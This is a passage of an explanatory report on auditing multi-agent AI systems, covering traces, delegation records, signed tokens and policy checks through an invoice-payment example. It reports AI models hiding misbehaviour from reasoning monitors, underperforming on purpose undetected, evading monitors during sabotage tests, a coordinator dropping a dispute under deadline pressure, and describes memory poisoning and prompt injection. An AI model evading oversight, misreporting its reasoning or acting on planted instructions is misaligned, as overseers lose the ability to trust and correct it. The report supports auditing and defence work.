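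In another set of runs of the same system, 98 of 554 worker agents passed on no findings, and the system treated this as "nothing found". About half the workers had stopped at exactly their step limit. If the checking agent ran out of steps after invoice 16 and returned an empty list of disputes, the coordinator could conclude that the whole batch had none. The result of each subtask should therefore include whether the agent finished it.

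### Influence through shared memory

When the influence comes through shared memory, an auditor has no message to compare. Suppose the coordinator looks up the supplier of invoice 17 in the company's shared notes and finds "Disputes with this supplier settled, pay on receipt", which another agent wrote in March about a different dispute. If the coordinator leaves the condition out because of that note, the messages from the current run would not explain why.

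The trace may contain a span for the lookup, but that span's parent is the coordinator's run. The span for writing the note belongs to a trace from March, which the operator may already have deleted. An auditor could connect the two if every memory entry carried the identifier of the span in which it was written, and every lookup recorded which entries it returned and in which version. Storing only the current text isn't enough, because agents may rewrite a note after others have read it.

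Errors in memory can outlast the run that produced them. Liu cites earlier work in which agents copied a wrong record into later tasks, and other work in which a stored conclusion influenced the observations that then seemed to confirm it. In one handoff Sun and colleagues describe, a memory note came to look like an authorization.

Attackers can use the same route by planting false entries in an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, links it to agents that drift from their goal, ignore what other agents tell them or act against their own reasoning. An auditor who sees a payment agent ignore a clear warning should therefore also check what the agent had read from memory.

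### What studies of failed runs found

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled MAST, the best-known classification of such failures, from traces of seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read 150 traces closely and settled on 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then helped extend the work to 1,642 traces.

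Failures between agents made up 32.3% of those found in the larger set. They include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. They also include mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action, which account for 13.2% of all failures and can occur within a single agent. So at most about 19% of all failures were faults in what agents told each other or how they used it.

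In the invoice run, the coordinator withheld information and the payment agent failed to ask about it, so two labels fit the same loss of information. Cemri and colleagues note that the same missing information can have several causes. The wrong payment looks the same whether the coordinator left out the condition or the payment agent ignored it, so a reader has to compare the parts of the handoff before choosing a label.

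The models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the percentages may be out of date even where the categories still apply. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that allows several labels per run. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same faults occur in runs that reach the right one.

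### What injected faults reveal about traces

Researchers can also cause a fault deliberately and check whether the traces reveal it. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool for this on top of OpenTelemetry. It records the sending and receiving of a message as separate spans, which the standard conventions do not. Each span contains a short preview of the message and a hash, a value computed from the text that changes if any character changes. Matching hashes would show that the payment agent's program received exactly what the coordinator sent. The hashes would also match in the invoice run, because the condition was already missing when the coordinator sent the message.

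The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages and imitate tool and model errors, but its first validation used only one-second delays. The team ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. The tool also labels its injected faults in the trace, so the validation measured how far a delay spreads, not whether a reader could find an unlabelled fault.

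Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and removed every label that would reveal the fault. They had 275 traces, including fault-free runs, and asked five language models to name the type of fault in each. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The table shows how often it had the right type among its first three guesses.

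| Injected fault | Sign of it in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Slow tool | About 15 extra seconds | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Different recipient from the normal run | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | Extra time, often hard to separate from the agent's own work | 7 |
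| Corrupted tool output | Different content from the normal run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Different tool from the normal run | 3 |
| Repeated tool call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail (a safety check) bypassed | A "pass" for a request that broke the rules | 1 |
| Oversized text in the model's input | Output much larger than in the normal run | 0 |

Some of these scores depend more on the model reading the trace than on what the trace records. The model rarely named the fault when an agent made three identical calls in a row, though a simple program could count them. Zhang and colleagues did not test such programs. Other faults leave a trace that looks normal unless the reader knows what should have happened. One of the smaller models found oversized text 55 percentage points more often when it also received a fault-free run of the same task. The extra run did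 not help with bypassed guardrails, because the fault-free run also showed a "pass".

The ten faults did not include a summary that omitted a condition. Such a summary would also look normal to someone who read only the message or the result. But an auditor could find the omission without a second run, because the checking agent's report, earlier in the same trace, shows what the message should have contained.

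### Why the agent handed over

An auditor who has found the missing condition will want to know why the coordinator handed over at that point and why it left out the dispute. The span shows that the coordinator called `transfer_to_payment_agent`. If the operator stored the tool definitions, the auditor can see what else the coordinator could have called, perhaps a disputes agent or a tool for asking the manager. The trace does not show which of these it considered.

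The model's recorded reasoning may show why the coordinator left the dispute out of its message. Reasoning models write text while they work on a problem, and the coordinator might have written "17 is disputed, but the manager wants everything settled today, so I'll send them all." This would be strong evidence that it took the dispute into account and sent 17 anyway because of the deadline. It might instead have written "Review complete. Next step: payment." That leaves open whether it forgot the dispute, judged it unimportant, or left it out of its written reasoning as well as its message.

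The main argument for relying on recorded reasoning is that models need to write down intermediate steps to solve difficult problems, which limits their room to hide those steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews the evidence. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning, and Guan and colleagues (2026) found most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has also said that monitoring its models' reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

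This argument is weaker for routine handoffs. Choosing one of three transfer tools is easy, so a model can probably do it without writing out its reasoning. Recorded reasoning should be more useful for detecting an elaborate plan to deceive the manager than for explaining why a coordinator left out a sentence.

The text can also omit what drove the choice. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the computation behind the model's output, and monitorable if a reader or a program can use it to detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Reasoning might leave out the real cause of a decision and still reveal a forbidden payment, or a monitor might misread accurate reasoning. The auditor of the invoice run needs faithful reasoning because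 they want to know why the coordinator acted.

Training can make the text less informative. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reviews work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models penalized for bad reasoning kept exploiting flaws in their tasks while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of what they wrote.

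In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its recorded reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical report on the model, which also records a decrease on the company's standard tests of monitorability.

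OpenAI adds that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it judges Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in a product it was launching that day. The tests concern misbehaviour, not honest mistakes, so they do not show how often Astra's reasoning would explain why a condition was dropped. But they suggest that reasoning with no sign of misbehaviour should reassure an auditor less when it comes from Astra than when it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol.

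The argument that models must write down difficult reasoning may be weakening as well. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Nanda that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without writing out its reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which a model runs data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work internally. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was the precedent this set for other companies, which they feared would take the design further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

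Even where useful reasoning exists, the operator may not receive it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw reasoning text, while OpenAI returns only summaries for its o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models, as a deliberate safety measure. OpenAI monitors Astra's full reasoning, so a provider can have evidence that its customers lack. The customer's auditor has to work from a summary, which can omit details just as the coordinator's message can. If the payment service runs its own agent, the operator can't see that agent's reasoning unless the service agrees to share it.

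An auditor can test a suspected reason without relying on the model's own explanation. Suppose the manager had asked the coordinator to finish by five o'clock. The auditor could rerun the handoff a hundred times with that request and a hundred times without it. The test requires the same model version and the coordinator's full stored input. Sun and colleagues similarly placed a deadline ahead of the obstacle, and the handoff weakened or omitted the obstacle in 34.2% of episodes, compared with none in the controls. A clear difference in the auditor's test would show that the deadline makes this coordinator more likely to drop a condition, but the dispute over invoice 17 could still have been left out for another reason.

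## Whose authority an action was taken under

Suppose the auditor's reruns show that the five o'clock deadline made the coordinator drop the dispute. The auditor then has a likely cause for the payment of invoice 17, but still doesn't know whose permission the payment agent used. The finance manager granted authority to the coordinator. The payment agent might have acted under that grant, under its own, or under none.

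### Cause and authority

The parent links in a trace record what caused an action, but the authority for that action comes from a grant that somebody made, possibly weeks earlier. When a manager asks for a payment and an agent makes it straight away, the same request both causes and authorizes the payment, so readers can easily take the trace as a record of authority too.

Traces and delegations do not always match one to one. If the manager lets the payment agent pay the phone bill every month, a year's payments produce twelve unconnected traces under one delegation. A single run can also draw on several delegations, for instance when an agent reads delivery notes with the warehouse's permission and pays with the finance department's. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If those instructions cause a payment, the agent still makes it under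 the manager's authority.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes who had permission to act from who caused an outcome, and considers the second question largely open when several agents are involved. In its example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log records B's request, but not that A started the task or that B picked the add-on during the run. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. If the trace of the invoice run had split at the payment service, that service's records alone would score zero out of twenty on this measure.

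The gap is a problem for payments because the law already requires more than a record of the transfer. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) cites American rules on company accounts and European rules on payment services, which require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable.

### Two assignments that fit the same trace

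Mishra and Sharad (June 2026) prove that standard telemetry, the records that a system emits as it runs, cannot in general settle which delegation an action belonged to. An observer in their model has three things:

- the events, such as reading a file or sending a payment;
- the causal links between events, such as the parent links in a trace;
- the details of each event, such as the actor, the action, the resource, the outcome and the time.

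Another relation pairs each delegation *d* with every event *e* that took place under it. The observer doesn't have this relation.

Six events are enough to show the problem in the invoice example. Suppose the payment agent also has standing permission from the head of purchasing to pay overdue bills from important suppliers. Invoice 17 is overdue and comes from an important supplier. The agent works through a single queue that contains the manager's invoices and a courier's bill, and each step in the trace follows from the one before.

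| Event | Assignment A | Assignment B |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 16 | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Pay invoice 16 | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Read invoice 17 | Finance manager | Head of purchasing |
| Pay invoice 17 | Finance manager | Head of purchasing |
| Read courier's bill | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing |
| Pay courier's bill | Head of purchasing | Head of purchasing |

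The trace is identical under assignments A and B, including the timestamps. Under A, the agent exceeded the authority the manager granted, which covered only invoices that were in order. Under B, the payment may have been within the authority the purchasing head granted, and she is the person to ask about it.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Take at least two events, with any causal links and any details, and suppose that two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, were in force.
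2. Choose a group of the events, *S*, that contains at least one event and leaves at least one out. Assign *S* to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂.
3. Choose a different group, *S′*, in the same way. Assign *S′* to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂. The same events now have two different assignments.
4. Write out the telemetry for each assignment. It contains the events, the links and the details, none of which depend on the assignment, so the two versions are identical.
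5. Somebody who has only the telemetry therefore cannot determine which assignment was the real one.

In the table, *S* is the first four events and *S′* is the first two, but many other choices would have worked. If each delegation covers at least one event, six events can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways, and the payment agent's twenty transfers can be divided in more than a million ways.

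An investigator could rule out most of these by looking at the grants. If the purchasing head's grant had expired in September, or excluded payments above €500, it might not cover invoice 17. But that evidence comes from outside the telemetry, and it establishes whose authority the action was taken under only when the grants don't overlap.

### Recording the delegation at the moment of action

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the agent acts, so that nobody has to infer it afterwards. They set four conditions for such records.

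Each delegation identifier must refer to only one grant. If an operator reuses the manager's October identifier for her November grant, a search for that identifier will return events from both grants.

Delegations may not match traces one to one. A system that used the trace identifier as the delegation identifier would split a delegation that spans many traces and merge delegations that share a trace.

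When an agent passes on authority, the new delegation must include a reference to the delegation it came from. An auditor can then start from the authority a manager granted and find everything done under it, including by agents the manager had never heard of.

Different tools must describe the same kind of action in the same terms. Otherwise, an auditor looking for everything an agent shared has to know that one program records sharing as `addMember` and another as `createLink`.

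Fifth, when the records have to serve as evidence, the identifier must be bound to a person or service whose identity the system has checked. Otherwise, a compromised agent could record its actions under somebody else's delegation.

A session or task identifier doesn't reliably show which delegation an action was taken under, although using one seems easier because many systems already have it. Sessions are stretches of activity, so they don't necessarily line up with delegations, which are grants of authority. If the payment agent crashes and restarts, or starts three helpers, one delegation may be scattered over several sessions with nothing to connect them. In the six-event example, two delegations share a session.

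Mishra and Sharad attach the identifiers at a gateway between the agents and their tools. When the payment agent asks the bank's software to make a transfer, the gateway intercepts the call, checks which delegation applies and whose it is, and writes a record. The one for invoice 17 could contain these fields:

```
time                   2026-10-05T14:02:31Z
delegation_id          del-52
delegation_parent_id   del-51
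principal.user_id      finance-manager
agent.agent_id         payment-agent
tool.name              bank
action.semantic        invoke
resource.id            invoice-17
trace.trace_id         e40b...
```

Here `del-51` is the manager's grant to the coordinator, and `del-52` is the part of it that the coordinator passed to the payment agent. A search for `del-51` and its descendants would return the transfer even if the payment service had started a separate trace. The trace identifier is optional in this format.

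The gateway distinguishes facts it has established itself, such as the authenticated person, the tool and the time, from labels the agent supplied. If the two conflict, the gateway's version takes precedence. When the gateway cannot determine which delegation applies, it records the delegation as unknown instead of guessing, so an auditor can see that the information is missing.

Grouping actions by delegation can reveal that an agent has gone further than its task seemed to require. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarize fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, opens a table of staff pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read chat channel. These look like unrelated events in separate tools unless their records share an identifier for the delegation. A program can use that identifier to detect that the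 agent has reached a new kind of data without anyone widening the grant. It doesn't need the text of any message, but it can't determine whether the agent misunderstood the task, followed an attacker's instruction or had a good reason.

### The test on simulated workflows

To find out how badly existing methods perform without delegation identifiers, Mishra and Sharad simulated an organization with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Between 10% and 40% of users had at least two delegations in progress at once. Only 60–80% of events carried trace identifiers, depending on the tool. They simulated three workflows, running each 3,000 times. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and combined the results. In the second, agents started other agents and passed authority to them. The third involved many retries and changes of approach.

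The task was to find all the events in a given delegation. One method grouped events by trace identifier, or by session or task identifier where there was no trace identifier. Another grouped events that happened close together in time, using windows of five seconds to two minutes. A hybrid combined trace and session identifiers with time, user, agent and tool, which resembles what security teams do today. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method found.

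| Workflow | Disconnected pieces per delegation | Recall, traces alone | Recall, time windows | Recall, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work across tools | 35 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Several cooperating agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries and changes of approach | 55 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

All figures are medians. They follow the paper's table of results, since its discussion attributes some numbers to different methods.

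Traces alone did very badly on two workflows, but the simulator's settings account for much of that. In the parallel workflow, a delegation was spread over 35 disconnected pieces. If these were about equal in size, each would hold roughly 3% of the events, so a recall of 6% isn't surprising. Synthetic data can't show how often real delegations break up this way.

The result for cooperating agents is the most relevant to the invoice run, and traces did well in that case. Mishra and Sharad explain that the simulator gave each delegation in this workflow one connected trace, a match they call a coincidence of the set-up. That seems fair, since real traces often break where one agent hands over to another. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the payment service starts its own trace. Even with connected traces, 5% of the delegations had a recall of 0.5 or less.

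The other two methods look almost perfect in the table because recall doesn't fall when a method includes too much. A method that assigned every event of the day to the manager's delegation would have a recall of 1. The paper's measure of ambiguity shows part of this problem. It counts the ways of grouping the events that are consistent with the records, and for the hybrid the median ranged from 1,107 to 107,718. For traces alone it was 1 on all three workflows, so on two of them a reader relying on traces would have reached a single answer that left out about 95% of the events. Neither measure shows how many of the events that a method assigned to a delegation belonged to it, which is what somebody accused of authorizing a payment would most want to know.

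The gateway's recall was 1 because the experiment scored each method against correct answers taken from the gateway's own records. Mishra and Sharad state that this recall is perfect by construction. It also applies only to events that the gateway covered. Each simulated call had a 0.8 chance of going through the gateway, so its recall over all calls would have been about 0.8.

The storage and delay figures come from a smaller test in which agents made real tool calls, about 70,000 events in all. The delegation fields increased the average record from 341 bytes to 588, so a system with a million events a day would need about 247 megabytes more storage daily. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to the median call and no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both storage and delay to increase in production. The identifiers didn't make searches faster, but they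 made them simpler to write. A question that took 6 to 14 steps of matching and conversion without the identifiers took one to three with them.

### Whether the proof is trivial

The theorem shows only that nobody can recover a fact from records that omit it. The proof is short because the model defines telemetry as everything except the delegation, so the delegation is missing by definition. The same argument would apply to any other fact left out of the telemetry.

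The result still shows that no model can choose between assignments A and B from the trace alone, though a stronger model might catch some of the injected faults that the tested models missed.

Mishra and Sharad respond to the objection that an engineer could fix the missing field by adding an attribute called `delegation_id` and letting the agents fill it in. They argue that this would pass along a string without reliably showing whose authority an agent acted under. An agent could write the wrong identifier by mistake or on purpose, two programs could use the same identifier for different grants, and nothing would connect the payment agent's delegation to the manager's.

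A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, puts an identifier for the user who delegated authority in baggage, a set of labels that travels with the trace context. An auditor of the invoice run would then see the manager's name beside the payment, a clear improvement on the standard fields. But the label alone would not show that the authority had passed through the coordinator or, if the manager had made two grants that week, which one the agent used.

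The reply is convincing as an engineering argument, but the theorem does little to support it, because the theorem would still hold if a single plain attribute were enough to fix the problem.

### What a signed token proves

A gateway can record that the payment agent acted under `del-52`, but the bank may want proof that the delegation exists, which signed credentials can supply. Most proposals build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. An authorization server issues a token, a short-lived digital pass, and the receiving service checks the token before acting.

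Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another when it needs to call a further service. The new token can work in two ways. With impersonation, the payment agent receives a token that identifies only the manager, and the bank can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, the token names both. For the invoice run, its main fields could be:

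```
sub     finance-manager
aud     bank
scope   payments.create
exp     17:00
act     payment-agent
        act   coordinator
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the token carries. The actor, `act`, is the party using the token, and the `act` nested inside it is an earlier actor. The remaining fields identify the service that should accept the token, what the holder may do there, and when the token expires.

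The difference between the two kinds matters greatly for an audit, because with an impersonation token the bank would record that the manager paid invoice 17 herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often do impersonate users, for example by operating a website as the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), unmodified OAuth pushes developers either to let agents impersonate users or to give agents permanent keys with wide powers, and both make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

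If the bank trusts the issuer and the signature is valid, a delegation token proves that the issuer recognized the payment agent as acting for the manager, within a stated scope and until a stated time. It proves less about the coordinator, which it lists as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues require the receiver to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and classify earlier actors as "informational only". A bank following this standard could not refuse a payment on the grounds that it distrusted the coordinator. An auditor who counts the entries for earlier actors can also overcount the agents involved, since some implementations add the same agent again each time it exchanges its own token.

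The new token also doesn't stay tied to the old one after the exchange. If the manager withdraws the coordinator's permission at half past three, the payment agent's token may keep working until five, unless the operator has built a way to pass on the withdrawal.

The authorization server usually signs the token, so the bank relies on the server's record of what the manager wanted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate delegation token that the manager signs herself. This token refers to one token that identifies her and another that identifies the agent, and it lists the agent's privileges and the conditions under which they lapse. Her signature is better evidence that she made the grant, but it doesn't show whether she read it carefully.

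### Proving a longer chain

Several proposals try to make the whole chain checkable. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds a list with one entry for each step. Each entry names who granted permission, who received it, when, with what scope, and which server vouched for it. In the invoice run, the list could look like this:

| Granted by | Received by | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
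| Finance manager | Coordinator | 13:40 | Read invoices, make payments |
| Coordinator | Payment agent | 14:01 | Make payments |

The bank would check that the times are in order, that the recipient in each row is the grantor in the next, and that no row has a wider scope than the one above. These checks would catch a coordinator that tried to pass on a power it never had, such as adding new suppliers.

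A list of names is only as reliable as the evidence for each entry. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, warns that a server does not authenticate earlier actors just by copying them into a new token. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar formal result, in which one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. If nobody could verify the coordinator, the payment agent's valid credentials would not establish that the manager had authorized anything.

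*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes two grades of evidence. In a declared chain, the authorization server vouches for the sequence of actors. In a verified chain, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and each token contains a value computed from the proofs so far. An auditor who had kept the proofs could show that the coordinator took part, even if the coordinator's operator denied it. Both grades use an identifier that stays the same for the whole workflow, which covers part of what Mishra and Sharad ask for.

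The operator can also choose how much of the chain each recipient sees. The bank might see every actor, a selection of them, or only the payment agent. Hiding some actors protects the company, which may not want outsiders to learn how its systems work. But if the bank sees only the payment agent, it can't consider the other actors in its decision, even if a record of them exists.

Prasad and colleagues leave out rules for merging branches. If the coordinator sent the invoices to two checking agents at once and combined their reports before paying, the final token would contain only one path. An auditor would have to reconstruct the other path from separate tokens.

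Withdrawing authority becomes harder as chains get longer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, limits each agent to the authority that everyone above it in the chain holds at the moment of action. If the manager withdraws her grant, the payment agent immediately loses that authority. In the six-event example, this would remove too much if it also cut off the purchasing head's separate grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that handles this case by withdrawing single links, so an agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorization remains. The record then has to identify which path the agent used for each action, or the ambiguity between assignments A and B returns.

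None of these formats had become the common one by October 2026. *AI Identity* reports that a project at NIST, the American standards institute, was among those to identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business use. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes another signed list of steps. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth group added agents that act for users to its formal remit in June, according to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), which counts several dozen competing drafts. Another IETF group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as a starting point for its own document, so the text may still change a great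 deal.

### What a valid credential leaves out

A credential alone proves that the payment agent had permission to pay, but not that a particular transfer used that permission. Somebody has to record the credential, or a reference to it, beside the action. *SARC* requires every entry in a trace to identify the chain of people and agents, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority in force and the rules checked. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose extending the trace context to carry identity, delegation and the current state of authorization. They also propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep records, because the agent's operator could dispute evidence that a third party drew from the agent's records alone.

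In their design, authority can change during a run. The manager might approve payments up to €10,000 at the start and a larger payment an hour later. An auditor needs to know which approval was in force when each transfer went out, so the design includes a separate type of record for these changes.

A more basic limit is that a scope such as `payments.create` does not distinguish disputed invoices from others. The manager authorized payment only of the invoices that were in order, but the token gave a general permission to make payments. The bank could find every signature in the chain valid and still pay invoice 17. McGuinness states that his draft does not standardize who may act for whom. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of the message's content and the company's own business rules. These limits are reasonable for a credential format, but a policy check is needed to determine whether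 the payment broke the manager's condition.

Payment systems can narrow this gap because a payment has definite contents. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's authorization as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the mandate no longer matches. *Provable Authority* proposes a further check just before the money moves. A service looks up the agent's authority in the same company record that governs human staff, checks that the supporting evidence is still current, and reserves the amount against the agent's limits, so that two simultaneous payments can't both use the last €1,000. The service issues a single-use credential only after these steps succeed.

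The result for invoice 17 would depend on when the manager signed the mandates. If she signed them only for the nineteen approved invoices, after the checking agent had reported, the payment agent would have no valid mandate for invoice 17. If she signed all twenty at the start to save time, the mandate for invoice 17 would match the payment, and the service would stop it only if the evidence it checks included the dispute.

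## Whether a trace can show that a policy was enforced

A payment service that is supposed to block disputed invoices can still pay invoice 17. Perhaps nobody wrote the rule into the service, the check didn't run, the check returned the wrong verdict, or the program sent the money despite the right verdict. All four failures end in the same successful transfer, so an auditor can't tell from the payment span alone which one occurred.

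### Four facts about a policy check

A policy check tests whether a stated rule allows an action. For example, a company's rule might be that agents must not pay a disputed invoice until the finance manager has settled the dispute. To show that the company enforced this rule on invoice 17, its records must establish four facts.

| Fact | Record that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The rule existed | A dated version of the policy that was in force at the time of the payment |
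| A check ran | A span for the check, often called a guardrail span, or an entry in the gateway's log |
| The check gave a verdict | The result in that record: allow, refuse or ask a person |
| The software obeyed the verdict | After a refusal, no transfer at the bank; after "ask a person", an approval event before the transfer |

The standard fields do not cover the rule, so the operator has to add a custom span. For invoice 17 it could contain:

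```
policy_check
  action      send_payment, invoice 17
  rule        no-disputed-invoices, version 4
  evidence    checking agent's report
  verdict     refuse
```

The evidence field matters as much as the verdict, because a check that used only the coordinator's message would find no dispute and allow the payment, and its span would record a pass.

Attempted actions can be mistaken for completed ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that checks each action before it runs. The paper tests FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the text that tools return. AgentDojo's scoring gave a 0.9% attack success rate against one version of FORGE, but it counts some attacks as successful once the agent attempts the harmful call, even if FORGE blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues reclassified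 the attacks in which FORGE had blocked every such call as failures, the rate was 0.2%. In the invoice 17 example, the bank's list of transfers would show whether the money went out.

### When the record of a check is missing

Now suppose the auditor finds the payment of invoice 17 but no `policy_check` span. If the system records only refusals, the check may have allowed the payment. There may also have been no check. Or the check may have run, and perhaps even refused the payment, but its record was lost or fell outside the sample.

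*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes the same problem with delegation identifiers, which is that ordinary telemetry does not distinguish an action without a delegation from one whose delegation record is missing. The operator has to decide in advance what a gap will mean. If the gateway records every verdict, including "allow", and numbers its checks consecutively, a missing number means a record was lost. If the bank lists twenty transfers and the gateway numbered only nineteen checks, one transfer went unchecked.

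Sampling can remove the evidence that a policy was enforced. Suppose a company follows AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* and traces only a sample of its routine operations, but all of the others. If it classes invoices under €500 as routine, it often can't tell from its traces whether it checked a particular small payment.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

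Even with perfect records, a monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what is possible for a monitor that watches one run step by step and can halt it before the next step. Such a monitor has no knowledge of later steps or of other runs. It follows that any policy it enforces must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run by itself.
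2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair the breach. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a breach stand in the hope of a repair.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so by some definite step.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. In symbols, let Γ be the set of allowed runs. For every run σ outside Γ, there is a step *i* such that every run that begins with the first *i* steps of σ is also outside Γ.

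Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the "file read" state. The dispute rule works in much the same way, but with a separate state for each invoice. The checking agent's report changes invoice 17 from "clear" to "disputed", and the manager's decision changes it back. The monitor stops the payment agent if it calls `send_payment` while the invoice is disputed. The monitor only needs to store whether each invoice is disputed, not the whole trace.

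No finite trace can show a breach of a rule that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice, because the payment could still come. Adding a deadline of Friday at five turns the rule into a safety property, since a trace can then show that the deadline passed without payment. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent neither pays the invoice nor postpones the deadline. So although Schneider's result shows that every policy this kind of monitor can enforce is a safety property, the monitor can't enforce every safety property. A monitor that can also take actions, such as making the payment, can enforce more policies.

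### Rules that no single trace can settle

Suppose a purchasing agent knows its company's secret maximum price, €10,000, and its offers to a supplier must reveal nothing about that maximum. The trace shows an offer of €9,000. This reveals nothing if the agent would have offered €9,000 whatever the maximum was, but if the agent always offers 90% of the maximum, a supplier who has noticed the habit can work out the secret. The offer is the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the agent followed the rule.

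*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for policies of this kind, which are conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is the rule that a system's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. A system that arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or the secret follows this rule, because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A narrower version that always outputs the secret breaks the rule, but the original system could have produced every one of its runs, so nobody could detect the violation by inspecting those runs one at a time.

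One strict form of the secrecy rule requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, even if the secret differs. An auditor could test the purchasing agent by rerunning it repeatedly, as with the coordinator's deadline, changing only the secret maximum and comparing how often each offer appears.

A limit on an average over many runs is also a hyperproperty. If disputes must be reported within one hour on average, whether a three-hour delay in one run breaks the limit depends on the delays in all the other runs. Stored traces are enough to check this if the operator kept all of them or a fair sample.

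A monitor can protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, it could forbid the purchasing agent from writing to any supplier after reading the maximum price. That would keep the secret but also stop negotiations that reveal nothing.

### Three permitted payments that break a shared limit

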